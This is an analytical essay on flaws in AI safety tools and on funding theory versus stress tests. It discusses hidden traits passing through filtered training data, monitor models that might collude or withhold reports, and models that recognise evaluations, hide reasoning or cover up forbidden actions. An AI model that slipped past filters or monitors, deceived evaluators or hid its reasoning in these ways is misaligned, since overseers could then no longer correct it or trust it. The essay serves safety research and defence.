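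They also tested how closely the teacher and student had to be related, using many training settings for each pairing. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the typical increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
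| Pythia, same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every pairing produced more successes than chance would explain, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. But it was much stronger within one model. The medians also leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect between different models.

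### When screening fails for other reasons

A trait may survive screening because the screen missed something a better one would catch, rather than because the trait spread subliminally. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a hidden preference answered ordinary instructions. A judge that knew the preference removed suspicious answers, but students from other model families still acquired it. Later investigators found that people and language models could often spot subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text.

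Developers have had similar problems outside deliberate tests of subliminal learning. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, examines Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing the 7 per cent of prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect on the tendency. When the team kept those prompts but used answers from other models, it disappeared.

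The team doubts that subliminal learning was the cause, because the two Gemini models started from different parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo's results make that argument less decisive but also suggest that transfer between different models is usually weak. Evans suspects that the filters missed subtle associations in the text.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In November, Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of poisoned examples can depend on the clean data around them, so judging each example separately may not be enough.

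Researchers are therefore trying to detect what a dataset would teach a model, not just what it appears to contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses the training data to recover prompts that reflect the hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the changes such data would make to a model correlate with the teacher's steering vector. This correlation might also help auditors.

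An earlier remedy, liminal training, keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, then gradually relaxes the constraint. Yanagisawa and others reported in 2025 that it suppressed transfer in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, it reduced accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent.

### Earlier work on distillation and poisoning

The simplified proof needs little more than calculus, so someone could have derived it years earlier, but nobody appears to have done so for filtered data. Behrens and Zdeborová came close in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (June 2025), a month before Cloud and colleagues. They had teachers memorise random data, then trained students on the teachers' output probabilities for part of it. The students could answer some questions about the rest, occasionally all of them. A teacher's outputs on some examples can therefore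 reveal information about others, but this was knowledge from the same task, not an unrelated preference that survives a filter.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Aden-Ali and colleagues, cites research on data poisoning, including a 2024 paper by Halawi and others, showing that a dataset can transmit signals that no single example reveals. That is a good reason to distrust screening one example at a time. But the finding is too general to meet the specificity test, because it would not have led a reader to expect a model's preference for owls to be transmitted through the random numbers it generates.

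Cloud and colleagues published the experiment and the theorem together, so the publication date doesn't show which prompted the other. The theorem only partly explains the result. "We don't know exactly how it works," Cloud said in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*.

| Entry | Filtered data that still carries traits |
|---|---|
| First stated | July 2025, Cloud and colleagues, by experiment and argument together |
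| First derived or shown in a toy model | July 2025, the same paper, a theorem about one small step and a test on a small network |
| First measured in the tool on real models | July 2025, the same paper, more than 60% against 12% for the control |
| First acted on | 2025, Yanagisawa and others, liminal training, an experimental remedy |
| Transmission | The experiment and the theorem share authors |
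| Specificity | This tool and this failure in the 2025 paper; only a general danger in the earlier work on poisoning |
| Counterfactual | Likely within a year for the discovery that filters fail; unclear for transfer through unrelated data |
| Gaps in the record | The order in which the team found the effect and proved the theorem; possible closer precedents in older work on distillation |
| Verdict | Mixed: the experiment and its theory appeared together |

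## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six failures. The row on missed cases has two dates in the column for acting on the flaw, because acting on a flaw can mean different things. Anders and colleagues tried a remedy in a toy model in March 2024. A year later, *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, included absorption among its measures and added ways to detect partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents.

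| Tool and tacit assumption | First stated | First derived or shown in a toy model | First measured in the tool | First acted on | Did the later party know the earlier work? | Verdict and strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models: raters differ only by noise | 2020, Noothigattu and colleagues | 2020, the same paper; December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues, for hidden context | December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues | December 2023, the same team | No documented link to the 2020 paper | Mixed. Moderate: the test used partly relabelled data |
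| Sparse autoencoders: each feature is one direction | 2022, Elhage and colleagues | 2022, Liu and others; April 2024, Shai and colleagues | May 2024, Engels and colleagues | May 2024, the same team | Yes, through shared authors | Mixed. Strong on dates, weaker on whether the weekday circle is one feature |
| Sparse autoencoders: a latent fires whenever its feature is present | February 2024, Till | February 2024, Till; October 2024, absorption in a toy model | September 2024, Chanin and colleagues | March 2024, Anders and colleagues; March 2025, *SAEBench* | One co-author had read Till's drafts, but the paper doesn't cite Till | Theory first. Strong on order, weak on influence |
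| Monitors: a model that detects misconduct will report it | 1985, Tirole, for people; by 2023, Carlsmith, for AI | 1985, Tirole; 2004, Tennenholtz, for programs | 2026, Shi and others, a mild form | 2026, *PROVE* | Some experimenters cite the AI warnings; no documented link to Tirole | Theory first. Strong on order, weak on whether the strategic form occurs |
| Attribution maps: the map depends on what the model learned | 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi | May 2018, Nie and colleagues | 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi | June 2018, Sundararajan and Taly | Yes, through citations | Mixed, experiment first. Strong |
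| Filtered data: clean-looking outputs can't pass on a trait | July 2025, Cloud and colleagues | July 2025, the same paper | July 2025, the same paper | 2025, Yanagisawa and others | The same team did both | Mixed. Weak on order: theorem and experiment appeared together |

### How one rule changes one verdict

None of the cases in the table is a purely empirical surprise. The closest is the measurement of absorption, which began when Chanin and colleagues encountered a puzzle while evaluating autoencoders for another purpose. It is still classified as "theory first" because an earlier argument counts whether or not the discoverers used it.

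If an earlier argument counted only when there was evidence that the discoverers had drawn on it, Till's post and the toy model of March 2024 would both be excluded. The first date would then be September 2024, and the verdict would change to empirical surprise.

This change would not alter the other five verdicts. Tirole would lose credit for the warning about monitors, but Carlsmith would keep it, because Khullar and colleagues cite Carlsmith's warning in their experimental paper. The 2020 paper on Bradley–Terry fitting would no longer count either, but that case would still be mixed, because Siththaranjan and colleagues published a theorem and an experiment together. The links in the remaining rows are either documented or within one team.

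Redefining "first measured" would matter less. Chanin and colleagues note that other researchers had already found latents missing more cases than expected, in papers and updates from May to July 2024. Counting those unexplained results would date the measurement a few months earlier, but still after Till's argument.

### Flaws that follow from a formula

In the cases of Borda counting, absorption and collusion, the premises were available in writing. Reward models and autoencoders have loss functions, games have payoffs, and anyone can work out what these favour. Theorists could therefore show that the flaws were possible without a trained network, and in all three cases some version of the argument came before the measurement.

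Guided backpropagation also has a written formula, yet experimenters noticed its fault two years before Nie and colleagues explained it. Theorists do not always derive the flaws that they could. In sparse autoencoders, for example, Sun and others found in 2025 that latents which fire on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell later showed that, under the loss function, the best way to represent a single varying quantity is with two opposite latents, unless the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, in which case one latent is best. Theorists could have derived this from the loss function before the pairs were found.

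The case of filtered training data only partly fits the pattern. The training rule determines the direction of one small step, but whether a particular trait transfers depends on how that trait is entangled with the trained network's other outputs.

The row on single directions is the clearest exception. An autoencoder's formula doesn't indicate how a language model represents the days of the week. The assumption was about the network under study, so people had to look at networks to find out it was false.

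### Belief states and circles

Shai and colleagues predicted a shape inside a trained network before they measured it. They could do so because they had built the source of the training data.

One of their tests shows that this was a demanding prediction. The source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about it, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. A network trained only to forecast the next bit might have merged beliefs that share a forecast. The distances between its internal states closely tracked the distances between beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for the distances between forecasts.

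Nobody has a comparable description of the source of English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoided this problem by putting a known source into ordinary-looking prose. A hidden variable that moved around a ring of eight states steered the text, and a student model trained on that text. Linear regression on the student's activations recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs, while a control model that hadn't trained on the steered text did not track them. This extends the prediction to more realistic text, but the researchers still knew what to look for because they had planted the variable.

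Later work suggests that even the calendar circles were within reach of theory. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from how often words occur near each other. Suppose that for two months this depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. The table of co-occurrences then stays the same if every month moves forward one place. For a table with that symmetry, standard linear algebra gives patterns that are waves around the year, and the slowest pair of waves assigns month $j$ the coordinates

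$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

These twelve points lie on a circle. Word-embedding models turn words into lists of numbers using only co-occurrence. They learn the strongest patterns in a table of co-occurrences, so they should learn the circle. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that named two months, presumably because other seasonal words show the same pattern.

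In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. In both cases other researchers had already found the shape. The mathematics for the circle was old, but until 2024 few people had a reason to apply it to the months. Theorists could more clearly anticipate experiment by predicting the shape of a family of words that nobody has examined.

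The line between the two groups of flaws is therefore less fixed than it looks. Theory can predict what a network represents, given the right facts about its training data. For most features that matter to safety, such as deception, nobody yet knows which facts those are.

### Size and frequency

Every known figure for how large or common a flaw is in real models came from an experiment. Theory usually gave only the direction of an effect or a limit on it. The Borda theorem doesn't predict how often a reward model will prefer a harmful answer, and the one-step theorem doesn't predict how many student models will inherit a love of owls. Two rows still lack their most important figure: the share of a language model's features that need several dimensions, and how often a monitor would strategically stay silent.

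Theory predicted what would increase absorption but could not predict its rate. Till's argument implied that autoencoders would learn more combinations if they were wider or pushed harder toward sparsity. Chanin and colleagues then found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser autoencoders, and some absorption in every one they tested, including those trained on small Llama and Qwen models. But the rate depends on how often features occur together in real text, which Till had no way of knowing.

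Experimental figures can also depend heavily on the design and dataset tested. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although the autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Tang and colleagues had reported recovery of about 85 per cent for several designs on other artificial data. Neither result gives the recovery rate for a real language model, whose true features nobody can list.

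### What toy models added

Every row includes a simplified system as a step between the argument and the real tool, though the attribution case used one mainly for a proof. Toy models were quick to build. Anders and colleagues tested Till's argument within three weeks, whereas the measurement on a real language model took seven months.

The experiments also produced a result their builders did not expect. Anders and colleagues thought combination latents would be most common when two features always had matching strengths, since the pair then behaves like a single unit. But the autoencoders learned the combinations more cleanly when the strengths varied independently, which Till's argument gives no reason to expect.

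But a result in a toy model can suggest the wrong mechanism in a large one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and converts 14 to February in its late layers. Small networks trained on wrap-around arithmetic compute with circles, which had made it natural to suppose that language models use their circular representations of the calendar in the same way. The work on toy networks was right that these circles existed but misleading about their use. Remedies may not carry over from toy models either, as *Broken Latents* reported for matched weights.

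### How long old theory waited

Some of the theory in these cases was decades old when someone applied it to the tool, and some was new work on the tool itself. For the old theory, counting from publication exaggerates the delay, because nobody could have applied a result before the tool existed. Counting from when both the result and the tool were available is fairer.

| Old theory | Available by | Applied to the tool | Total wait | Wait once the tool existed |
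|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores follow win totals | 2004 | 2023 | 19 years | About 3 years |
| Conditions for an optimal sparse dictionary | 2010 | 2026 | 16 years | About 3 years |
| Supervisors may collude with those they watch | 1985 | 2023, with no documented link | 38 years | Little or none |

The three-year delay for reward models is counted from 2020, when researchers were already training language models on human preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite an even earlier link between the two fields, a 2005 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm that connected this kind of learning with voting rules. The delay for dictionary theory is counted from 2023, when sparse autoencoders for language models became popular. This delay did less harm than its length would imply, because Till had explained the main mechanism by early 2024 without using the older results.

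Shai and colleagues also drew on existing theory, in their case from the study of chaotic systems, but they did so a month before Engels and colleagues reported the circles. In the filtered-data case, there seems to have been no specific result to draw on.

New theory came quickly once data had puzzled researchers. Neither Till nor Nie and colleagues began by looking for flaws in the formula alone. Till was prompted by feature splitting and wrote about five months after one of the first papers on these autoencoders. Nie and colleagues set out to explain strange pictures from guided backpropagation, a method then four years old.

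Theory also made flawed assumptions look sound in four of the six cases. Work on rankings supported Bradley–Terry fitting, proofs showed when dictionary learning recovers true features, and the axioms behind integrated gradients made its scores look principled. For single directions, Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical paper by Jiang and others that supported the linear representation hypothesis. That paper modelled language with binary variables. A weekday has seven values in a fixed order, so such a model was unlikely to reveal the circle. In the other two cases, economists had warned about supervisors from the start, and nobody seems to have offered a proof that filtering was safe.

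### What the six cases leave out

The list includes only known flaws, and flaws usually become known once someone has measured them, so it is unsurprising that every row includes an experiment. The cases also aren't independent, because two concern the same tool and several researchers appear in more than one row or on both sides of a single discovery.

A list of known flaws also can't show how reliable either approach is. If theorists issued 40 specific warnings and 4 proved right, while experimenters ran 400 tests and 4 found a flaw, the list would contain 4 successes for each approach. It would look the same if theorists had issued only 4 warnings and been right every time.

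Few failed predictions are on record. The failed expectation about Llama's arithmetic was recorded partly because the researchers found an interesting mechanism instead. Other predictions, such as the effect of near-duplicate responses on commercial reward models, are still unresolved. Although these have not been shown to be false, leaving them out of the count makes theory look as much better as leaving out failures would.

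Tests that find nothing are just as hard to interpret. An and Du describe an example from auctions run by neural networks. To check that bidders have no reason to lie, developers search for the most profitable lie. A weak search misses it, so the auction appears safe in training but fails against a stronger search. A weak stress test could mislead a monitor's builders in the same way.

When an experiment finds no problems, that result may also hold only for the kind of data tested. Among about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 autoencoder, Dorrell found no violations of the optimality conditions on text like the training data, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

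## Whether to fund more theory or more stress tests

Funders have to divide their money between theory and stress tests before they know which flaws the next safety tools will have, or whether anyone could deduce those flaws from theory. Six known cases can't determine the right split, just as Project Hindsight and TRACES couldn't determine how much to spend on basic research. But the cases do suggest which facts a funder would need, and a simple model can show how much each one matters.

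### Where the money goes now

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants asked for money and 60 received it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts grants at £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" in the UK government's launch announcement. The number of rejected applications fits that view, although some were presumably weak.

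There is no published split of funding between theory and experiment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists fields roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, without a budget for each. Grants have gone to both ends of the list. Renaissance Philanthropy, one of the partners, funded Duclaux and colleagues through the programme to formalise collusion between programs. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism and information design, which study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour, to the control of AI systems. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* describes a grant for more reliable stress tests, which would counteract a model's awareness of being tested.

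This mix is a poor guide to the whole field, because UK AISI chose areas that it thought safety researchers underrated. The funding may not continue. In February the institute promised another round in summer 2026, but it later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

Figures for other funders are less complete. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, both back the Alignment Project, but UK AISI's announcement doesn't list their individual contributions.

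The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund's grants support a benchmark and two sets of evaluations of AI agents, but also a University of Toronto study of how sanctions regulate groups of language models.

The laboratories don't appear to publish what they spend on safety research, so outsiders have to estimate it by counting teams and people. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including teams for evaluations, stress-testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but none named for theory. Names are weak evidence of what teams do, since a team that works on oversight may well prove theorems. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time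 researchers work on breaking models down into components to see how they compute.

### The laboratories' turn to near-term work

Some of those researchers have changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

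This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to produce. Lindsey also describes urgent problems. Developers catch much misconduct by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time.

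Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment. Its co-authors include Josh Engels and Lewis Smith, who had both questioned the idea that every feature is a single direction.

Both teams have mainly shortened the time within which research has to produce results. They have not simply moved from theory to stress tests, since taking a network apart was always experimental work. The shorter limit could hurt theory, because some of the warnings in the six cases took much longer than 18 months to matter. Till's argument about sparse autoencoders would have met the limit, since Chanin and colleagues measured absorption seven months later. But Noothigattu and colleagues objected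 to pooling raters about three years before anyone measured the problem in a reward model, and the wait was about as long for Carlsmith's warning about monitors. A team with an 18-month limit would have had little reason to pursue either warning, so teams outside the laboratories would have to.

### The case for theory

Theory costs less than experiments. Till argued in a few pages that autoencoders would learn combinations of features. Chanin and colleagues had to use a language model and train more than 200 autoencoders to measure this. The Alignment Project offers its grantees cloud computing because many experiments cost more than academics can normally afford.

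A theorem can also cover systems that nobody has built. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the programme, argues on UK AISI's website that provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Training searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the designers never thought to test. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not only the cases someone tried. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who also advises the programme, makes the same argument about human attackers, who also look for cases that testers missed.

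Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't want), shares the worry about future systems. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* demoted these evaluations to second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now mainly studies how trends such as longer training tasks and models' greater awareness of being tested shape their behaviour. That work still involves many experiments, so Apollo's decision is a stronger argument for predictive research than for pure mathematics.

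Theory can also show researchers which experimental results to distrust. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made thousands of comparisons without allowing for chance, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Similarly, a researcher who tests 16,000 latents for a link with deception at the usual 5 per cent threshold should expect about 800 to pass even if none is linked.

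Méloux and colleagues point out that attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and several other tools produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and compare it with specific alternatives. They also think the field needs to know which of its questions are identifiable, because more experiments won't help with a question that the data can't settle.

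The strongest objection to funding more theory is that it can send a whole field in the wrong direction. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the theory of superposition did this by convincing researchers that they had to untangle a network's features with tools such as sparse autoencoders before they could study them. Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and faults in the model's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

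Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Readable neurons in one image model don't prove that language models never use superposition. But if the essay is right, researchers spent years building tools for a mostly avoidable problem because of a plausible theory, and they corrected the mistake by looking more closely at real networks.

Dung and Mai note that even a correct mathematical guarantee of safety may define safety too narrowly and so permit some catastrophes, or may apply only to systems that perform too poorly for anyone to use.

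### The case for stress tests

Experiments reveal problems that nobody thought to derive from theory. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had language models read records from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and look for anything odd. They found cases in which the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. They also found signs of unusual emotion, which nobody would have thought to look for based on a formula for training a chatbot.

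The team argues that researchers need regular feedback from proxy tasks, present-day problems that resemble those they expect to face later. Otherwise, they can work for years on something elegant without learning whether it helps. Experiments also show how large a flaw is, as they did in all six cases. A developer with twenty possible faults to fix needs to know which affect one answer in four and which affect one in a million.

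Stress tests also seem more likely than theory to persuade developers to act. If a model inserts a security hole into monitoring software, Google DeepMind's researchers want to be able to tell whether it was scheming or confused. They note that anyone who raises the alarm will need rigorous evidence to justify serious action. A theorem showing that such behaviour is possible is unlikely to stop a product launch. Developers don't seem to have acted on the voting-theory results, whereas *SAEBench* added absorption to its benchmark within six months of researchers measuring it.

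A good test result, however, is informative only if the test is sound. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Google DeepMind's team concedes that this can ruin an evaluation that took great effort to build. More realistic tests help for a while, but the team expects models to recognise those too. It suggests suppressing this awareness with steering vectors, but that adds another tool with its own assumptions. If suppressing awareness also changes how the model would behave in real use, the test no longer measures that behaviour accurately.

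The same team describes interpretability as good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore prefers to look for evidence that a model did something wrong in a particular case, and does not try to prove that a model is safe in general. This is a sensible way to use experiments, but it does not show what happens in the cases nobody examined, which is what Lincoln and Goldwasser care about.

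### An invented budget

These arguments all support some spending on each approach, but they don't show how much. A small model, in which every number is invented, makes the trade-off clearer.

Suppose a funder can afford ten projects of equal cost. Half of all flaws can be derived from a tool's formula, and the other half depend on what a model learned in training. A theory project has a 0.20 chance of finding any given flaw of the first kind and a 0.02 chance of finding one of the second. For a stress test, those chances are 0.05 and 0.15. Each project succeeds or fails independently of the others.

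Four theory projects all miss a derivable flaw with probability $0.80^4$, and six tests all miss it with probability $0.95^6$. With $t$ theory projects and $s$ tests, the share of flaws that someone finds is therefore

$$1-\tfrac12\left(0.80^{t}\times0.95^{s}\right)-\tfrac12\left(0.98^{t}\times0.85^{s}\right)$$

| Theory projects | Stress tests | Derivable flaws found | Training-dependent flaws found | All flaws found |
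|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 89% | 18% | 54% |
| 6 | 4 | 79% | 54% | 66% |
| 4 | 6 | 70% | 65% | 68% |
| 2 | 8 | 58% | 74% | 66% |
| 0 | 10 | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The mixed budgets find the most flaws because of diminishing returns. The tenth theory project mostly searches for derivable flaws that the first nine have already found, while nearly all the training-dependent flaws remain undiscovered. Every split in the table with two to six theory projects comes within two percentage points of the maximum, so a funder gains little by choosing carefully between three and five.

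### Which inputs change the answer

Changing one number at a time shows which numbers deserve attention. The table shows how the money is split, so when theory costs half as much, four tenths of the budget buys eight theory projects.

| Change to the model | Best split, theory to tests | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 6 | 68% |
| Theory costs half as much | 4 to 6 | 78% |
| Tests cost half as much | 3 to 7 | 83% |
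| Both cost half as much | 4 to 6 | 89% |
| Theory costs twice as much | 0 to 10 | 60% |
| Only 20% of flaws are derivable | 0 to 10 | 72% |
| 80% of flaws are derivable | 9 to 1 | 76% |
| A theory project's chance with a derivable flaw is 0.10 | 1 to 9 | 60% |

If research becomes cheaper, the funder can find many more flaws but should divide the money in almost the same way. Once theory is cheap, the funder can find most of the derivable flaws with the same share of the budget, and spending more on theory would reveal few more. Making theory more expensive changes the split much more, because in this model theory was only slightly better value than testing to begin with.

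The share of flaws that are derivable matters most, and nobody knows it. We can't estimate it from the six cases, because people chose them partly because someone had written about the theory. Suppose the funder thinks 20 per cent and 80 per cent are equally likely. The number of flaws found changes linearly with that share, so the funder should act as if it were 50 per cent and choose the four-to-six split again. This falls about 6 or 7 points short of the best split for whichever figure is true. Funding only tests would fall 27 points short if 80 per cent of flaws are derivable, and putting nine tenths of the budget into theory would fall more than 30 points short if only 20 per cent are. A mixed budget is therefore a reasonable hedge even for someone who knows very little.

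The least realistic assumption is that projects find flaws independently of one another. Dung and Mai recommend favouring safety techniques that don't fail in the same cases as other techniques, sometimes even over more reliable ones, and the same reasoning applies to research projects. Ten theorists who trained in the same department may all notice the same flaws and miss the same ones. Suppose each theory project has a 0.40 chance of finding each flaw in one half of the derivable flaws, and no chance of finding the rest. The average chance is still 0.20, but ten theory projects now find only 34 per cent of all flaws instead of 54, and the best split becomes two theory projects and eight stress tests. If the tests overlap in the same way, with a 0.30 chance of finding each flaw in one half of the training-dependent flaws and no chance for the others, the best split gives theory six or seven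 tenths. A funder might learn more by asking how different the next project is from the last one than by asking whether it is theoretical.

Flaws also differ in the harm they do. If derivable flaws were twice as harmful as the others, the split that prevented the most harm would be six to four. The model leaves out false alarms too. A theory project may warn of a flaw that never occurs in practice, and someone then has to pay for a test to find out.

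### People who carry results between fields

In the model, a flaw counts as found as soon as one project finds it, but the people who build the tool also have to hear about it. Voting theorists and builders of reward models had the pieces of the Borda result for about three years before anyone combined them, and there is no documented link between Tirole's work on supervisors and the first experiments on AI monitors. Sometimes the cheapest project may be to pay somebody to read another field's literature and explain it to engineers.

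The model can give a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose tool builders hear of only half of what each theory project finds, but learn of every test result because the tests use their own models. With four theory projects and six tests, the share of flaws that builders know about falls from 68 per cent to 58, which is less than the 60 per cent they would get from ten tests. If the funder gives up one of the six tests to hire someone who makes sure that all the theory findings reach builders, the share rises to 64 per cent. But if the hire raised the proportion of theory findings that reach builders from a half to less than about four fifths, the funder would do better to spend everything on tests.

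The Alignment Project already pays for something like this. Besides funding, UK AISI can give each project an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout. An economist who has never trained a language model can then learn early that a result rests on an assumption no real system meets. Bergemann and Morris's grant also brings in established experts from the field that studied dishonest supervisors decades ago.

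But contact between people doesn't guarantee that they pass on an idea. Joseph Bloom read drafts of Till's argument and later supervised the team that measured absorption, yet that team seems to have worked out the explanation on its own. Passing on ideas also brings little recognition. Someone who tells a laboratory that an economics paper from the 1980s applies to its monitors has discovered nothing new and may have nothing to publish. If the laboratory then avoids a failure, nobody will notice. Academic departments are unlikely to fund such work on their own, which is a decent reason for a philanthropist or a government to do so.

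### What AI does to the cost of theory

The collusion project shows how quickly rigorous theory is becoming easier to produce. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models did most of the proof-writing, which took two months. Some of the proofs came from an agent that worked directly with Lean, trying steps and responding to the results of its checks.

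The researchers didn't have to trust the agents, because Lean checks every step of a proof. Readers still have to trust ten definitions that the team added to an existing library of logic, since Lean would just as easily accept a proof about the wrong definition. The work also refuted an example from the 2022 paper that introduced DupocBot, so cheap formal proofs could help check old safety arguments as well as produce new ones.

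Software may benefit from theory sooner than neural networks. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, which presents the work of its stress-testing group, includes a report that language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. The software around a monitor, which logs commands and stops agents, can have such a specification, but nobody has one for reporting misconduct honestly.

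AI proofs can also save only the part of a theory project's budget that goes on proving. If that is half the budget, free proofs would halve the project's cost, as in the second row of the table, but they would cut it by only a fifth if the other four fifths goes on understanding the tool and deciding what to prove. And if proofs become almost free, theorists can produce possible flaws faster than anyone can check whether they occur. Voting theory is already in that position, with four proven problems and only a few measurements, most of them from 2026.

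### Automated tests

Tests are getting cheaper too. Anthropic's bug bounties pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties it had run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers.

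The company judged its own success. Jailbreaks are also unusually easy to test, because a system can try an attack, see at once whether the classifier missed it, and try again thousands of times. When a monitor strategically withholds information, testers get no such feedback, because nobody can tell from the report that something is missing.

Automated audits of a model's internal activity are more ambitious. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was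 being evaluated but didn't say so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This kind of audit once took a team of specialists weeks, but developers could start running it on every new version of a model.

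In the invented budget, cheaper tests moved the best split only slightly, to three to seven. If both kinds of research get cheaper at the same rate, the split doesn't change. So AI gives funders a good reason to expect more from each pound, but only a weak reason to change the split unless it makes one kind much cheaper than the other. AI might also change the chances of success. An agent that can run a thousand slightly different tests may find rare flaws that a person running ten would miss, although the tests will overlap heavily if one model designed them all.

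### Choosing what to formalise

If machines can write proofs and run tests, the bottleneck may be deciding which assumptions to examine. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the Alignment Project, says that alignment's general goals may be simple to state but that making them concrete still requires a lot of research.

The reward-model case supports this. Tournament statisticians had long known most of the Borda proof, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' main contribution was the hidden variable. An AI system asked in 2020 to prove theorems about Bradley–Terry fitting could have produced many correct ones that all assumed a single rater. Choosing the wrong requirements can also do harm, as with attribution maps, where completeness and linearity looked reasonable until the impossibility theorem was proved.

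The collusion project is in the same position now. Lean can confirm that cooperation appears once programs have enough information about each other, but not that those programs resemble language models. Duclaux and colleagues write that the theory needs much more work before it applies to realistic systems. They suggest using interpretability tools to find out what information one model could get about another's computation, so the next useful step for this theory is an experiment.

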